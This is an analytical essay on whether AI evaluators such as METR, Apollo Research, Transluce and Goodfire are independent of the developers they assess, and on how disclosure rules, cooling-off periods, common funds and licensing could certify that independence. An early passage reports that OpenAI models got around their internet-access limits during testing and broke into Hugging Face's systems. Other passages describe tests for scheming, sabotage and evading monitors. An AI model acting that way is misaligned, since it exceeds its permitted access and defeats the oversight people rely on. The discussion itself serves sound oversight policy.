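# Certifying that AI evaluators are independent of AI developers: disclosure rules, cooling-off periods and common industry funds

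## Who evaluates AI developers and who pays for it

AI evaluators are outside organisations that test AI developers' models or check how developers manage the risks of those models. Developers here are the companies, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, that build the most capable general AI models. Developers also test their own models, and until recently most outside work was limited to running some tests on a nearly finished model, through remote access shortly before its release, and reporting the results. In 2026, evaluators began to work inside developers' offices, and six companies promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors. California and dozens of countries now want to make AI audits mandatory, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). As governments and the public rely more on evaluators' findings,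 it matters more whether evaluators depend on the companies they judge.

### What evaluators do

Capability tests measure whether a model can do things that might cause serious harm. For GPT-5, OpenAI had outside teams test, among other things, whether the model could plan laboratory work, attack computer systems and carry out long tasks on its own. Alignment tests measure how a model tends to behave, especially whether it works against the people who are supposed to control it. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in this question, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 for strategic deception, sabotage and "scheming", which means pursuing a goal while hiding it (*Scheming research*).

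Evaluators also test safeguards by trying to get past the filters and monitors around a model. Some look at company practices, such as whether a developer monitors all the AI agents it runs internally and who reads the alerts.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, sorts outside assessments by what the developer wants from them. An evaluator may confirm the developer's own results, such as by rerunning a test in which a model fell just short of a danger threshold. It may use its own methods to check whether the safety claim holds under a different kind of test. Or it may add expertise and staff that the developer lacks, which the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation. Supplementation can be valuable, but it is closer to contracting than to judging, and an organisation that does both for the same developer is in an awkward position.

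A model evaluation tests what a model does, while an audit of an organisation checks whether the company keeps to a standard, such as a law or its own published safety policy. Auditors read records, interview staff and inspect systems. Neither check can replace the other, because a developer can ignore its own rules even if its model passes every test, and a scrupulous developer can still build a dangerous model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to test models, whereas an Illinois law requires a yearly independent audit of compliance. METR, the best-known evaluator, once took care to distinguish evaluations from audits. An older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says that METR had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or that it provided meaningful oversight.

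The line has since blurred, partly because of an accident in 2026. During internal testing, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught this, because the trouble arose much earlier in development and because many risks depend as much on a company's controls and procedures as on the model. An evaluator has to work inside the company to examine those controls and procedures.

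### The kinds of evaluator and their money

Small specialist organisations, several of them nonprofits, do much of the work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that relies on grants and donations. It refuses cash from developers for its evaluations but accepts free use of their models. In a hostile but detailed critique, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) regards this free use as payment in kind worth millions of dollars.

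Donations can also link evaluators to developers. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face incident with METR, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of work on AI risk. Gyges points out that Coefficient Giving's main donors are investors in Anthropic. METR recently received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had financed at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reported in September that the next wave of such funding depended on AI companies' stock market listings. So an evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still rely on donors whose wealth rises and falls with that developer's value.

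Transluce is a nonprofit research lab with charitable status in the United States. It accepts no payment for its current work at OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and desks. Apollo Research offers a product, Watcher, alongside its evaluations. An evaluator that also sells a product may come to see developers as customers, whatever its intentions.

Commercial firms depend on investors and clients. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer, and has built a software platform for it. Accenture, a consultancy that owns the AI firm Faculty, is one of Anthropic's evaluators.

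Governments also run evaluators, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Taxpayers fund both, so neither needs developers' money, but both need developers to give them access to models before release. OpenAI gave early versions of its o3 model to both, and to METR, Apollo Research and the firm Pattern Labs, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025).

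### The arrangements of autumn 2026

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, usually in its offices, with access close to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first case to March 2026, when one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

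In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and committed the company to "ongoing, employee-like access" for embedded evaluators, whom he compared to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed with a similar pledge.

Anthropic began with METR. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started to give a six-person METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results. The team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic also said that an independent evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially. Gyges objects that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. A bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor, so the comparison with banking is weak in this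 respect. Gyges also doubts that an organisation of about 35 people can keep track of one that employs thousands.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks differ a good deal:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It is studying whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice.
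- METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. A second study, of OpenAI's monitoring, is under preliminary agreement.
- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review the tests that OpenAI itself uses to detect deception and similar faults.
- Goodfire analyses the internals of models during training. Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

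Whether this amounts to "employee-like access" is disputed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the evaluators' remits were very narrow, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The critics are right about the access, since Transluce, one of the four evaluators, describes its own as "not comparable" to an employee's in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce will still have more access than outside evaluators have usually had, including to the raw reasoning of several models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally.

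On 29 September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a nonbinding accord with President Trump in which they pledged, among other things, to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. On 3 December they agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire its own external auditor to do the same. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

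### Who controls what the public reads

None of these evaluators fully controls what it publishes. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up rival developers. METR could still give its overall conclusions, disclose the redactions and say where its findings depended on the redacted material.

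METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI sees Transluce's report before release and may ask for the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further limit that Apollo Research accepted. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently.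 If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Publication of an assessor's findings can also be delayed. The principles that OpenAI issued for its outside assessors in September include time to fix problems before the findings appear, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This delay is sensible if a report describes a security hole that others could use, but it also lets a developer release a model, or a reassuring statement about one, before the criticism is published.

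There are decent reasons for most of these limits, and even Charnock and colleagues, who want embedded evaluation to expand, would give developers a narrow right to redact. But when redaction hides the evidence, readers can't check the conclusion and have to trust the evaluator. The evaluator's ties to the developer then become a large part of what readers have to judge by.

### A developer and its judge

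Goodfire has many of those ties to OpenAI at once. OpenAI chose Goodfire, controls what it can see and is the main audience for its work, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. A sale would have made OpenAI the employer of the people assessing it.

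Nothing suggests that Goodfire has softened a finding, and refusing that much money is some evidence that it hasn't. But an outsider cannot tell, because a lenient report may look just like an honest report on a safe model. A firm that hopes for a renewed contract has a reason to go easy on the developer, as does a researcher who hopes for a job there next year.

Three tools from other fields apply to different parts of this problem. Disclosure rules require an evaluator to report its ties to a developer, such as payments, shares or past jobs, so that others can take them into account. A cooling-off period makes people wait before moving between working for a developer and evaluating it. A common industry fund collects money from several developers and pays evaluators from the pool, so that no developer pays its own evaluators. OpenAI's protocols for its four evaluators already touch on disclosure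 and cooling-off.

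## What independence means and which ties weaken it

Disclosure rules, cooling-off periods and common funds act on the ties between an evaluator and a developer. But people who rely on an evaluator want an honest and accurate judgement, and a tie is only a reason to suspect that they are not getting one. Financial auditors have faced the same problem for decades, and most of their vocabulary fits AI evaluators well.

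### Independence in fact and in appearance

An evaluator is independent in fact when no tie to the developer has influenced its judgement. It is independent in appearance when it has no ties that would make an informed, reasonable outsider doubt that judgement. An evaluator can have either without the other. A researcher who owns shares in Anthropic may assess its models fairly, and one with no apparent ties may judge them leniently because of an old friendship nobody knows about.

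The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, uses both senses in Rule 2-01, its rule on the accountants who audit listed companies. The SEC will not treat an accountant as independent if the accountant is incapable of objective and impartial judgement, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude so. Because the test assumes a fully informed investor, an unfounded rumour doesn't disqualify an accountant, and an accountant can't pass by keeping a tie secret.

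The international code of ethics for accountants makes the same distinction between independence in fact, which it calls "independence of mind", and independence in appearance, which depends on what a reasonable and informed third party would be likely to conclude. METR has written a version for its own staff. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes it. Staff are to write down every potential conflict of the people working on a risk assessment and how those people contributed, then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read all this would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

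METR's question is stricter than the SEC's in one way, because trust in an evaluator can drop considerably before anyone concludes that it is incapable of fairness. But METR's own staff answer the question, and since they know their colleagues and mostly think well of them, they are likely to imagine a reasonable person who is forgiving.

A certificate of independence can attest that an evaluator's ties stay within set limits, but not that the evaluator is impartial. Payments, shareholdings, past jobs and marriages leave records, so an overseer can check what an evaluator states about them and punish a false statement. No record shows whether a researcher who wrote "low risk" would have written "moderate risk" without a tie to the developer. The researcher may not know either, so even a sincere declaration of impartiality is weak evidence of it. Whether such a certificate is worth having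 depends on how strongly ties affect judgement.

### The five threats

The accountants' code sorts the dangers to independence into five "threats". It was written with company accounts in mind, but each has a counterpart in AI evaluation:

- Self-interest: the accountant stands to gain or lose from the result. Hopes of another contract, or of a job at the developer, belong here.
- Self-review: the accountant has to judge work that the same firm did earlier. An evaluator that helps a developer design a safeguard and later tests it would be marking its own homework.
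- Advocacy: the accountant promotes a client's position so far that objectivity suffers. An evaluator that had campaigned for a developer's safety policy would find it awkward to report that the policy had failed.
- Familiarity: a long or close relationship makes the accountant too sympathetic to the client or too ready to accept its work. Embedded evaluators are especially exposed.
- Intimidation: real or perceived pressure deters the accountant from acting objectively. A developer that can withdraw access whenever it likes exerts this kind of pressure even if it never mentions the possibility.

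An accountant who faces a threat to independence has to judge whether it is at an acceptable level and, if it isn't, remove the cause, apply a safeguard or turn down the work. Most of the argument about AI evaluators has been about money, which is mainly a self-interest threat. Embedding evaluators with a developer gives them far better information about it, but it also increases the threats of familiarity and intimidation, and refusing payment reduces neither.

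### How a tie could bias a finding

The argument for regulating ties has three premises: ties give an evaluator a motive to favour one result over another, such motives shift the judgement of even honest people, and readers of the finding cannot see the shift. If all three are true, neither hiring honest evaluators nor reading their reports closely can solve the problem, and the remaining option is to limit the ties or at least disclose them.

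Few people dispute that ties to developers give evaluators a motive to favor them. The case for independence rules depends on the further claim that this motive can bias even honest evaluators. If it corrupted only dishonest ones, careful hiring and penalties for fraud would be enough.

Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman defended that claim for auditors in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), calling the process "moral seduction". They argue that auditors make a long series of small judgements, each defensible by itself, in a job that rewards leniency, and gradually come to see the accounts as the client does. This rarely involves a decision to betray the public, and even an auditor who would refuse a bribe may never notice it happening.

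That article is theoretical. The experimental evidence with the clearest numbers is in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore. In one experiment, 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms read five ambiguous cases and judged whether the accounts in each complied with accepted standards. Half imagined that the company whose accounts they were reading had hired them. The others imagined working for a different company that did business with it. The first group was on average 30% more likely to find that the accounts complied. Imagining the relationship was enough to produce this difference, since no client existed and no fee was at stake.

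Another experiment tested whether people in such studies simply say what their side wants to hear. Students read identical information about a company for sale, some as the seller's auditor and some as the buyer's. The experimenters then asked for a private estimate of the company's true value and promised a reward for coming close to the figure of impartial experts. The sellers' auditors still gave estimates that averaged 30% higher than those of the buyers' auditors, which suggests that the students believed their own biased figures.

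These experiments were short exercises with imaginary clients. Real auditors have much more money at stake, which should strengthen the bias, but they also face lawsuits and review by colleagues, which should weaken it. In a study of real audits of American companies in financial distress, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no significant link between the consulting fees an auditor earned from a company and the auditor's willingness to warn that the company might fail. They thought that fear of lawsuits and of a damaged reputation kept auditors honest. The experiments are strong evidence that honest people are susceptible to bias, but they don't show how large the effect is where penalties are strong. Penalties for AI evaluators are weak, because they mostly work under voluntary agreements.

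There is much more evidence from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review for the medical evidence network Cochrane, covered 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked (risk ratio 1.27, 95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (risk ratio 1.34, 1.19 to 1.51). Their conclusions also agreed less often with their own results.

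The review also supports the claim that readers can't see the shift, even with a good checklist. Lundh and colleagues compared the studies on the standard signs of poor method, such as faulty randomisation, and found that these did not explain the difference. The sponsored studies did somewhat better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment.

The review is limited evidence about whether sponsorship biases researchers' judgement. Companies may sponsor trials mainly of products they have good reason to think will work, or may compare a new drug with a weak rival, and either practice would produce favourable results even if researchers read the data without bias. The review is also about sponsorship by manufacturers, so it applies more directly to an evaluator that a developer pays than to one that accepts a gift from a developer's employee.

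How far this applies to AI depends on how much room the evidence leaves for interpretation. A biased evaluator can do little to change the score on a hacking task, because the model either solves it or doesn't. Much of the important work is less clear-cut. In the autumn assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. Judging whether overall risk is low is much more like the ambiguous cases in the auditors' experiment than like scoring a test.

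### Gifts from AI wealth

Transluce, one of OpenAI's four embedded evaluators, is hard to classify under any definition of independence. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, states that it had carried out no paid evaluations and received no revenue in 2025 from any developer itself. But 38% of its revenue that year came as unrestricted donations from the personal holdings of employees at companies it might have to evaluate (6% from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees).

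A reasonable person who knew this might still think Transluce could assess Anthropic fairly. The gifts came from Anthropic's employees, not the company, and the employees may have given because they want their employer watched more closely. But Transluce knows where the money came from and would struggle to replace a third of its budget. Under the accountants' code, if one listed client provides more than 15% of a firm's total fees for two years running, another accountant has to review the audit, and after five such years the firm must normally resign. The comparison is loose, because a client is a single body and a group of employees is not. Fifty modest gifts would leave Transluce much freer than two very large ones, but it does not report how many donors there were.

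Funding could also bias an evaluator against a developer. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI, and the larger share of the gifts came from employees of OpenAI's closest rival. If the money has any effect here, it would encourage Transluce to be too harsh. Goodfire, another of the four, has a more direct tie of the same kind, because Anthropic invested in it in April 2025 (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*). An unfairly harsh report is also a failure of independence, though critics of evaluators seldom worry about it. Transluce does commit to disclosing money from a developer's immediate competitors and their employees alongside its findings.

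A donor who holds AI shares but doesn't work for a developer is harder to classify. Transluce counts someone as a developer's employee only if they worked there at the time of the gift, so a founder who left last year with a fortune in shares would not be counted in the 32%. METR is stricter about employees, telling potential donors that it cannot accept gifts made by, or at the direction of, staff of frontier AI companies. Yet it accepted the RAND money, which traces back to investors in Anthropic.

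Such a donor might dislike a damaging report and give less the next year. Even a donor who never reads the reports gives the evaluator a motive to avoid lowering the company's value, because donations may fall with it. If gifts from Anthropic employees moved in step with the company's share price and the price halved, Transluce would lose 16% of its revenue, based on the 2025 figures. One evaluation is very unlikely to halve Anthropic's value, so the motive is weak for any particular report. But it affects every organisation funded by the same wealth, and in the same direction.

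*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the forum of the effective altruism movement, develops this worry. The movement's followers try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, and have paid for much of the research on AI safety. The post compares safety organisations that depend on wealth from Anthropic to an institute funded by the company whose drugs it evaluates. The drugs may be good and the researchers honest, but the institute is losing its ability to announce that a drug doesn't work. Safety organisations would likewise find it harder to argue that Anthropic should be constrained, even if the company is behaving well at the moment.

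The post also raises the problem of selection, since donors decide which organisations grow. If an evaluator that regularly embarrasses a developer fails to attract money and stays small, while a gentler one expands, the field becomes gentler even though no one's judgement has changed. This is awkward for certification because each surviving evaluator could truthfully certify that nobody had influenced it.

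### The fear of losing access

An evaluator that takes no money can still depend on a developer for models, computing power and internal records. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) account for this in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, which defines an evaluation as independent only if the evaluators can judge and publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the infrastructure for the tests. They cite work by Whittaker on researchers who rely on the industry's infrastructure and feel pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access.

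They ask whether an evaluator can choose what to test without the provider's approval, publish without restriction, continue its work from one model release to the next, and attack a model without risking its own access. An unpaid evaluator would have to answer "no" or "only partly" to several of these questions if the developer could redact its findings and end its access.

Adan and colleagues also count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, because the evaluator controls the money for the funded period, but they count free credits from a provider as only partly under its control. This distinction helps correct how people discuss METR's free use of developers' models, which Gyges compares to cash. Free use may put more pressure on METR than cash would, since a developer can end free access at any time but can't take back a grant that METR has already spent.

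Adan and colleagues applied their framework to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and found that teams which designed their own tests but did not control the infrastructure never had more than partial independence. This result follows in part from their definition of independence, which requires secure infrastructure, and the sample is small. The study is more convincing as a description of how a team can do most of the intellectual work on an evaluation and still be unable to repeat it without someone else's permission.

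The best evidence that fear of losing access changes what an evaluator does is METR's own account of its work on the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information for the report. METR explained that its need for good working relationships with these companies had affected the work. It let any company drop out silently before approving the use of its private information, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant".

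METR stands by its conclusions, and any careful writer leaves out weak and irrelevant claims. But outsiders can't tell whether METR would have been as quick to drop an equally weak claim that was flattering. The admission qualifies the premise that readers can't see the shift, because METR told them about it. Still, METR could report only the choices it had noticed itself making, and the biased auditors in the experiments would have had none to report.

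### Friends, spouses and shared beliefs

Many people who evaluate AI models know the people who build them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges, who quotes the disclosure, objects that the accounting profession would generally consider auditors conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing, and thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under such rules. He suggests that METR pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts in public. This would be a fair test, and the fee would be a small burden compared with the suspicion METR now faces.

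In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026), Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. If so, a certificate signed during the investigation could have truthfully omitted the board seat and soon been out of date. The reasonable-person test is hard to apply here because it matters when each spouse learned of the appointment, and an outsider can't easily find that out.

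Friendships and marriages fall under the familiarity threat, but shared beliefs don't fit well into any category. Many evaluators, and many people at Anthropic in particular, believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic for humanity. That belief could lead evaluators to trust a company too much because it seems to share their concerns, or to see danger in ambiguous evidence and judge every developer too harshly. It is also a natural belief for someone who chose a career testing AI for catastrophic risks. A rule against it would exclude much of the field while admitting people with the opposite conviction, who would be no more neutral. An overseer can reasonably ask about jobs, money and household members before certifying an evaluator, but if it asked about opinions, it would have to decide which ones were acceptable.

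### The criticism of the whole network

Bak-Coleman, a researcher, thinks that looking at evaluators one by one overlooks the ties between them. He criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations that published an open letter urging frontier companies to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He mapped the connections between AI companies, effective altruist charities and the forum's members, and found that the same names kept recurring. One METR board member, formerly its chief operating officer, had also been a founding adviser to Transluce. The chief executive of Guidelight, another forum member, had worked for OpenAI, an effective altruist philanthropic organisation, and a research centre and a forecasting institute that the movement's donors fund.

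He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all of them. He asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, the donor "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluators "Cleaner Futures". Few people would accept that placing a charity between the oil companies and their inspectors made the inspectors independent. He expects to hear that particular donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, or that particular former employees have sold theirs, and replies that he objects to the structure, not to anyone's intentions.

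The analogy is effective but not quite fair. An oil company's charity would presumably want less regulation of oil, while many of these donors pay for work that calls for stricter control of AI companies. A map of connections also shows a distant grant and a large shareholding with the same line, and a map of almost any small research field would look crowded. Bak-Coleman does not identify a finding that the network distorted, but he doesn't need one for his main claim, which is about whether the public can be expected to trust evaluators with these ties. His case about appearances is strong. But he goes too far in treating independence as ultimately a matter of what a reasonable observer would perceive, because a biased evaluator would do more harm if everyone trusted it than if nobody did.

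Other attacks are openly political. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the top companies, and that critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by the campaign group Foundation for Freedom Online, likens AI evaluators to what it calls the censorship industry, meaning the people who worked against disinformation on social media. It complains that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders and that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half of its funding from the federal government.

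Views on immigration have no bearing on whether a model can sabotage its developer's monitoring, so a reasonable and informed observer would disregard them. The complaint about RAND is more interesting because many other critics want public money to replace developers' money, while people who distrust the government see public money as another compromising tie. No arrangement will look independent to everybody, which is why the SEC and the accountants use the standard of a reasonable observer.

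### How evaluators and their defenders reply

Evaluators who accept donations stress that the gifts come without conditions. Transluce, for example, refuses any funding that would give the funder editorial control or put an area of research off limits. Such a policy stops donors from giving instructions, but they can still stop donating if they dislike a report.

Evaluators also disagree about which kinds of funding threaten their independence. METR accepts neither fees from developers nor gifts from their staff. Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price, never lets the fee depend on the result, and refuses separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. This approach has some merit, because a fee pays for a defined piece of work, after which neither side owes the other anything, whereas a grant can leave a lasting sense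 of obligation. But a firm that depends on fees needs the next contract and so has a reason to please its clients, which is a long-standing problem in auditing.

Defenders can also argue that evaluators have a reputation to protect, since they have little to sell except their credibility and being caught in a single cover-up could ruin it. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic over the early warning threshold, in a review for which it relied on the company's goodwill and private data. That is real evidence of independence in fact, but it doesn't show whether METR softened other criticisms, and an evaluator's reputation suffers only from failures that come to light. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a great reputation to protect when it approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which was paying it about $52 million a year for auditing and consulting. Both firms had collapsed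 by the end of 2002.

A stronger argument for allowing ties is that expertise is scarce. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating what models can do. Someone who has never trained a large model may not know where a developer could hide a problem. A rule that excluded everyone with a past or present tie would leave evaluators who looked independent but missed problems. This is a reason to set limits according to how strong and how recent a tie is, and to keep people from evaluating the particular companies they are tied to, but it doesn't make the ties harmless. Transluce already recuses anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in it directly or through a spouse, from evaluations of that developer's systems.

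Finally, evaluators have few other sources of funding. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and too small for the field that governments and companies now want. METR manages without gifts from developers' staff. It lists foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. But METR is the best-known evaluator in the world, and the same donors probably couldn't support a dozen lesser-known ones. If a certificate required that no money be traceable to AI wealth, some evaluators would probably have to close before anyone found replacement funding.

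## How a licensing regime could require evaluators to certify independence

Transluce and METR wrote their own rules on conflicts of interest, and either could relax its rules at any time. A licensing regime would make a statement of independence a legal condition of doing evaluations. Lawmakers would have to decide who signs the statement, when they sign it, who checks it and what the penalty is for a false one. Most of the AI laws and bills of 2026 settle only one or two of these points.

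### Self-declaration, registration, accreditation and licence

Under self-declaration, an evaluator can start work without anyone's approval once it has stated that it is independent. This costs almost nothing and keeps the field open to newcomers, but careless or dishonest evaluators can make the same declaration as scrupulous ones.

To register, evaluators give a public body their names and some facts about themselves, and the body adds them to a public list. It usually records these facts without judging them, so being on the list doesn't show that an evaluator is any good. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a California law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

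In accreditation, an expert body judges whether an evaluator meets a published standard and vouches for it if it does, though others may still do the same work without the body's approval. California's SB 813, enacted in the same month as AB 1405, works in much the same way. A state agency will designate organisations that demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods", but no developer has to hire one.

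A licence reserves some work for approved evaluators, so an assessment by anyone else does not count in law. Ohio's HB 628 would offer what it calls a licence, but nobody would be required to hold it, so it is effectively accreditation. Illinois requires the largest developers to have a yearly audit but does not require the auditor to hold a licence.

Licensed evaluators would still have to make declarations, because their ties differ from one developer to the next and change between evaluations. An overseer could revoke the licence if a declaration turned out to be false.

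### The auditor's yearly letter

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a nonprofit that the US Congress set up in 2002, after Enron collapsed, to oversee the auditors of listed companies. Its Rule 3526 is the closest thing American auditing has to a certificate of independence.

Before an accounting firm accepts a new audit client, it must describe in writing every relationship with the company, or with the people who oversee its financial reporting, that "may reasonably be thought to bear on independence". The description goes to the company's audit committee, the board members who hire and supervise the auditor. The firm must then discuss the possible effects of those relationships with the committee and document the discussion. At least once a year, the firm must repeat these steps and also affirm in writing that it is independent on that date.

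The committee therefore gets the facts as well as the firm's conclusion, and the firm can't leave out a relationship just because it thinks the relationship is harmless. A firm that has broken an independence rule also can't sign the usual affirmation. In 2019, the PCAOB's staff advised such firms to describe the breach, explain why they believe they can still judge impartially, and affirm that they are independent except for the breach.

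An AI version of the rule would have to require evaluators to send the letter to a public authority as well as to the developer's directors, and preferably to make it public. An audit committee has good reason to study an auditor's letter, because the shareholders it represents lose money if the accounts are wrong. But most of the people whom a dangerous model might harm are not shareholders, and a developer's directors might be content with a lenient evaluator.

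### The conditions for auditing a platform

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly audit of their compliance. Under Article 37, the auditor must have no conflict of interest with the platform. In particular, it may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and it must commit not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. It must also have proven expertise, as well as objectivity shown especially by adherence to a professional code or standard.

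The audit report includes the auditor's declaration of interests, and the platform has to publish the report, with confidential information removed if necessary. That makes the declaration more useful to outsiders than the American letter, which stays between the firm and its client. Both rules require a new statement every year, but the American one also makes the auditor discuss its ties with the client's audit committee, and a new auditor has to do so before taking the job.

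When the auditor signs the certificate, nobody can check the commitment about the following 12 months. Any breach would come to light after people had started to rely on the report, so an overseer would have to follow up a year later.

Article 37 does not create a licence for auditors. Platforms choose their own auditors, and the fines, of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, apply to platforms. The article sets no penalty for auditors who make false declarations.

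### Who signs, and when

An organisation knows about its own contracts, grants and investors, but it may not know what its staff own or where their spouses work, so its certificate has to rely on statements from individuals. International quality rules already require accounting firms to collect a confirmation, at least once a year, from everyone who has to be independent. But if only individuals signed, an organisation could blame a junior researcher for a conflict it should have noticed. It therefore makes sense for the organisation to certify to the overseer, after collecting a signed statement from each team member. The team leader should also sign, because the leader is most likely to know if a recused colleague gave advice anyway.

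Requiring a certificate before each evaluation works better than requiring one only when an evaluator applies for approval, because an evaluator can be independent of one developer and tied to another. Goodfire, in which Anthropic has invested, would have to give very different answers before evaluating Anthropic and before evaluating OpenAI. A certificate at the application stage can show that an evaluator has a sound policy and no permanent, disqualifying tie, but it can't cover a job two years later for a developer the evaluator had never dealt with when it applied.

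Embedded evaluators may stay with a developer for months, so a certificate from the first day can soon be out of date. Yearly renewal would be too slow to catch some of the most important ties. If a developer offers to buy its evaluator, as OpenAI reportedly considered doing with Goodfire, the overseer needs to know that week. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, proposes requiring experts who evaluate models for the European Commission to tell it immediately if they learn of anything that may compromise their independence, and to withdraw until it decides what to do.

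Immediate withdrawal is a strict rule, and a developer that disliked how an investigation was going could exploit it by offering the lead investigator a job. The overseer would need to decide such cases within days, and it should be able to let an investigator who has refused the offer continue.

### Who checks, and what a false certificate costs

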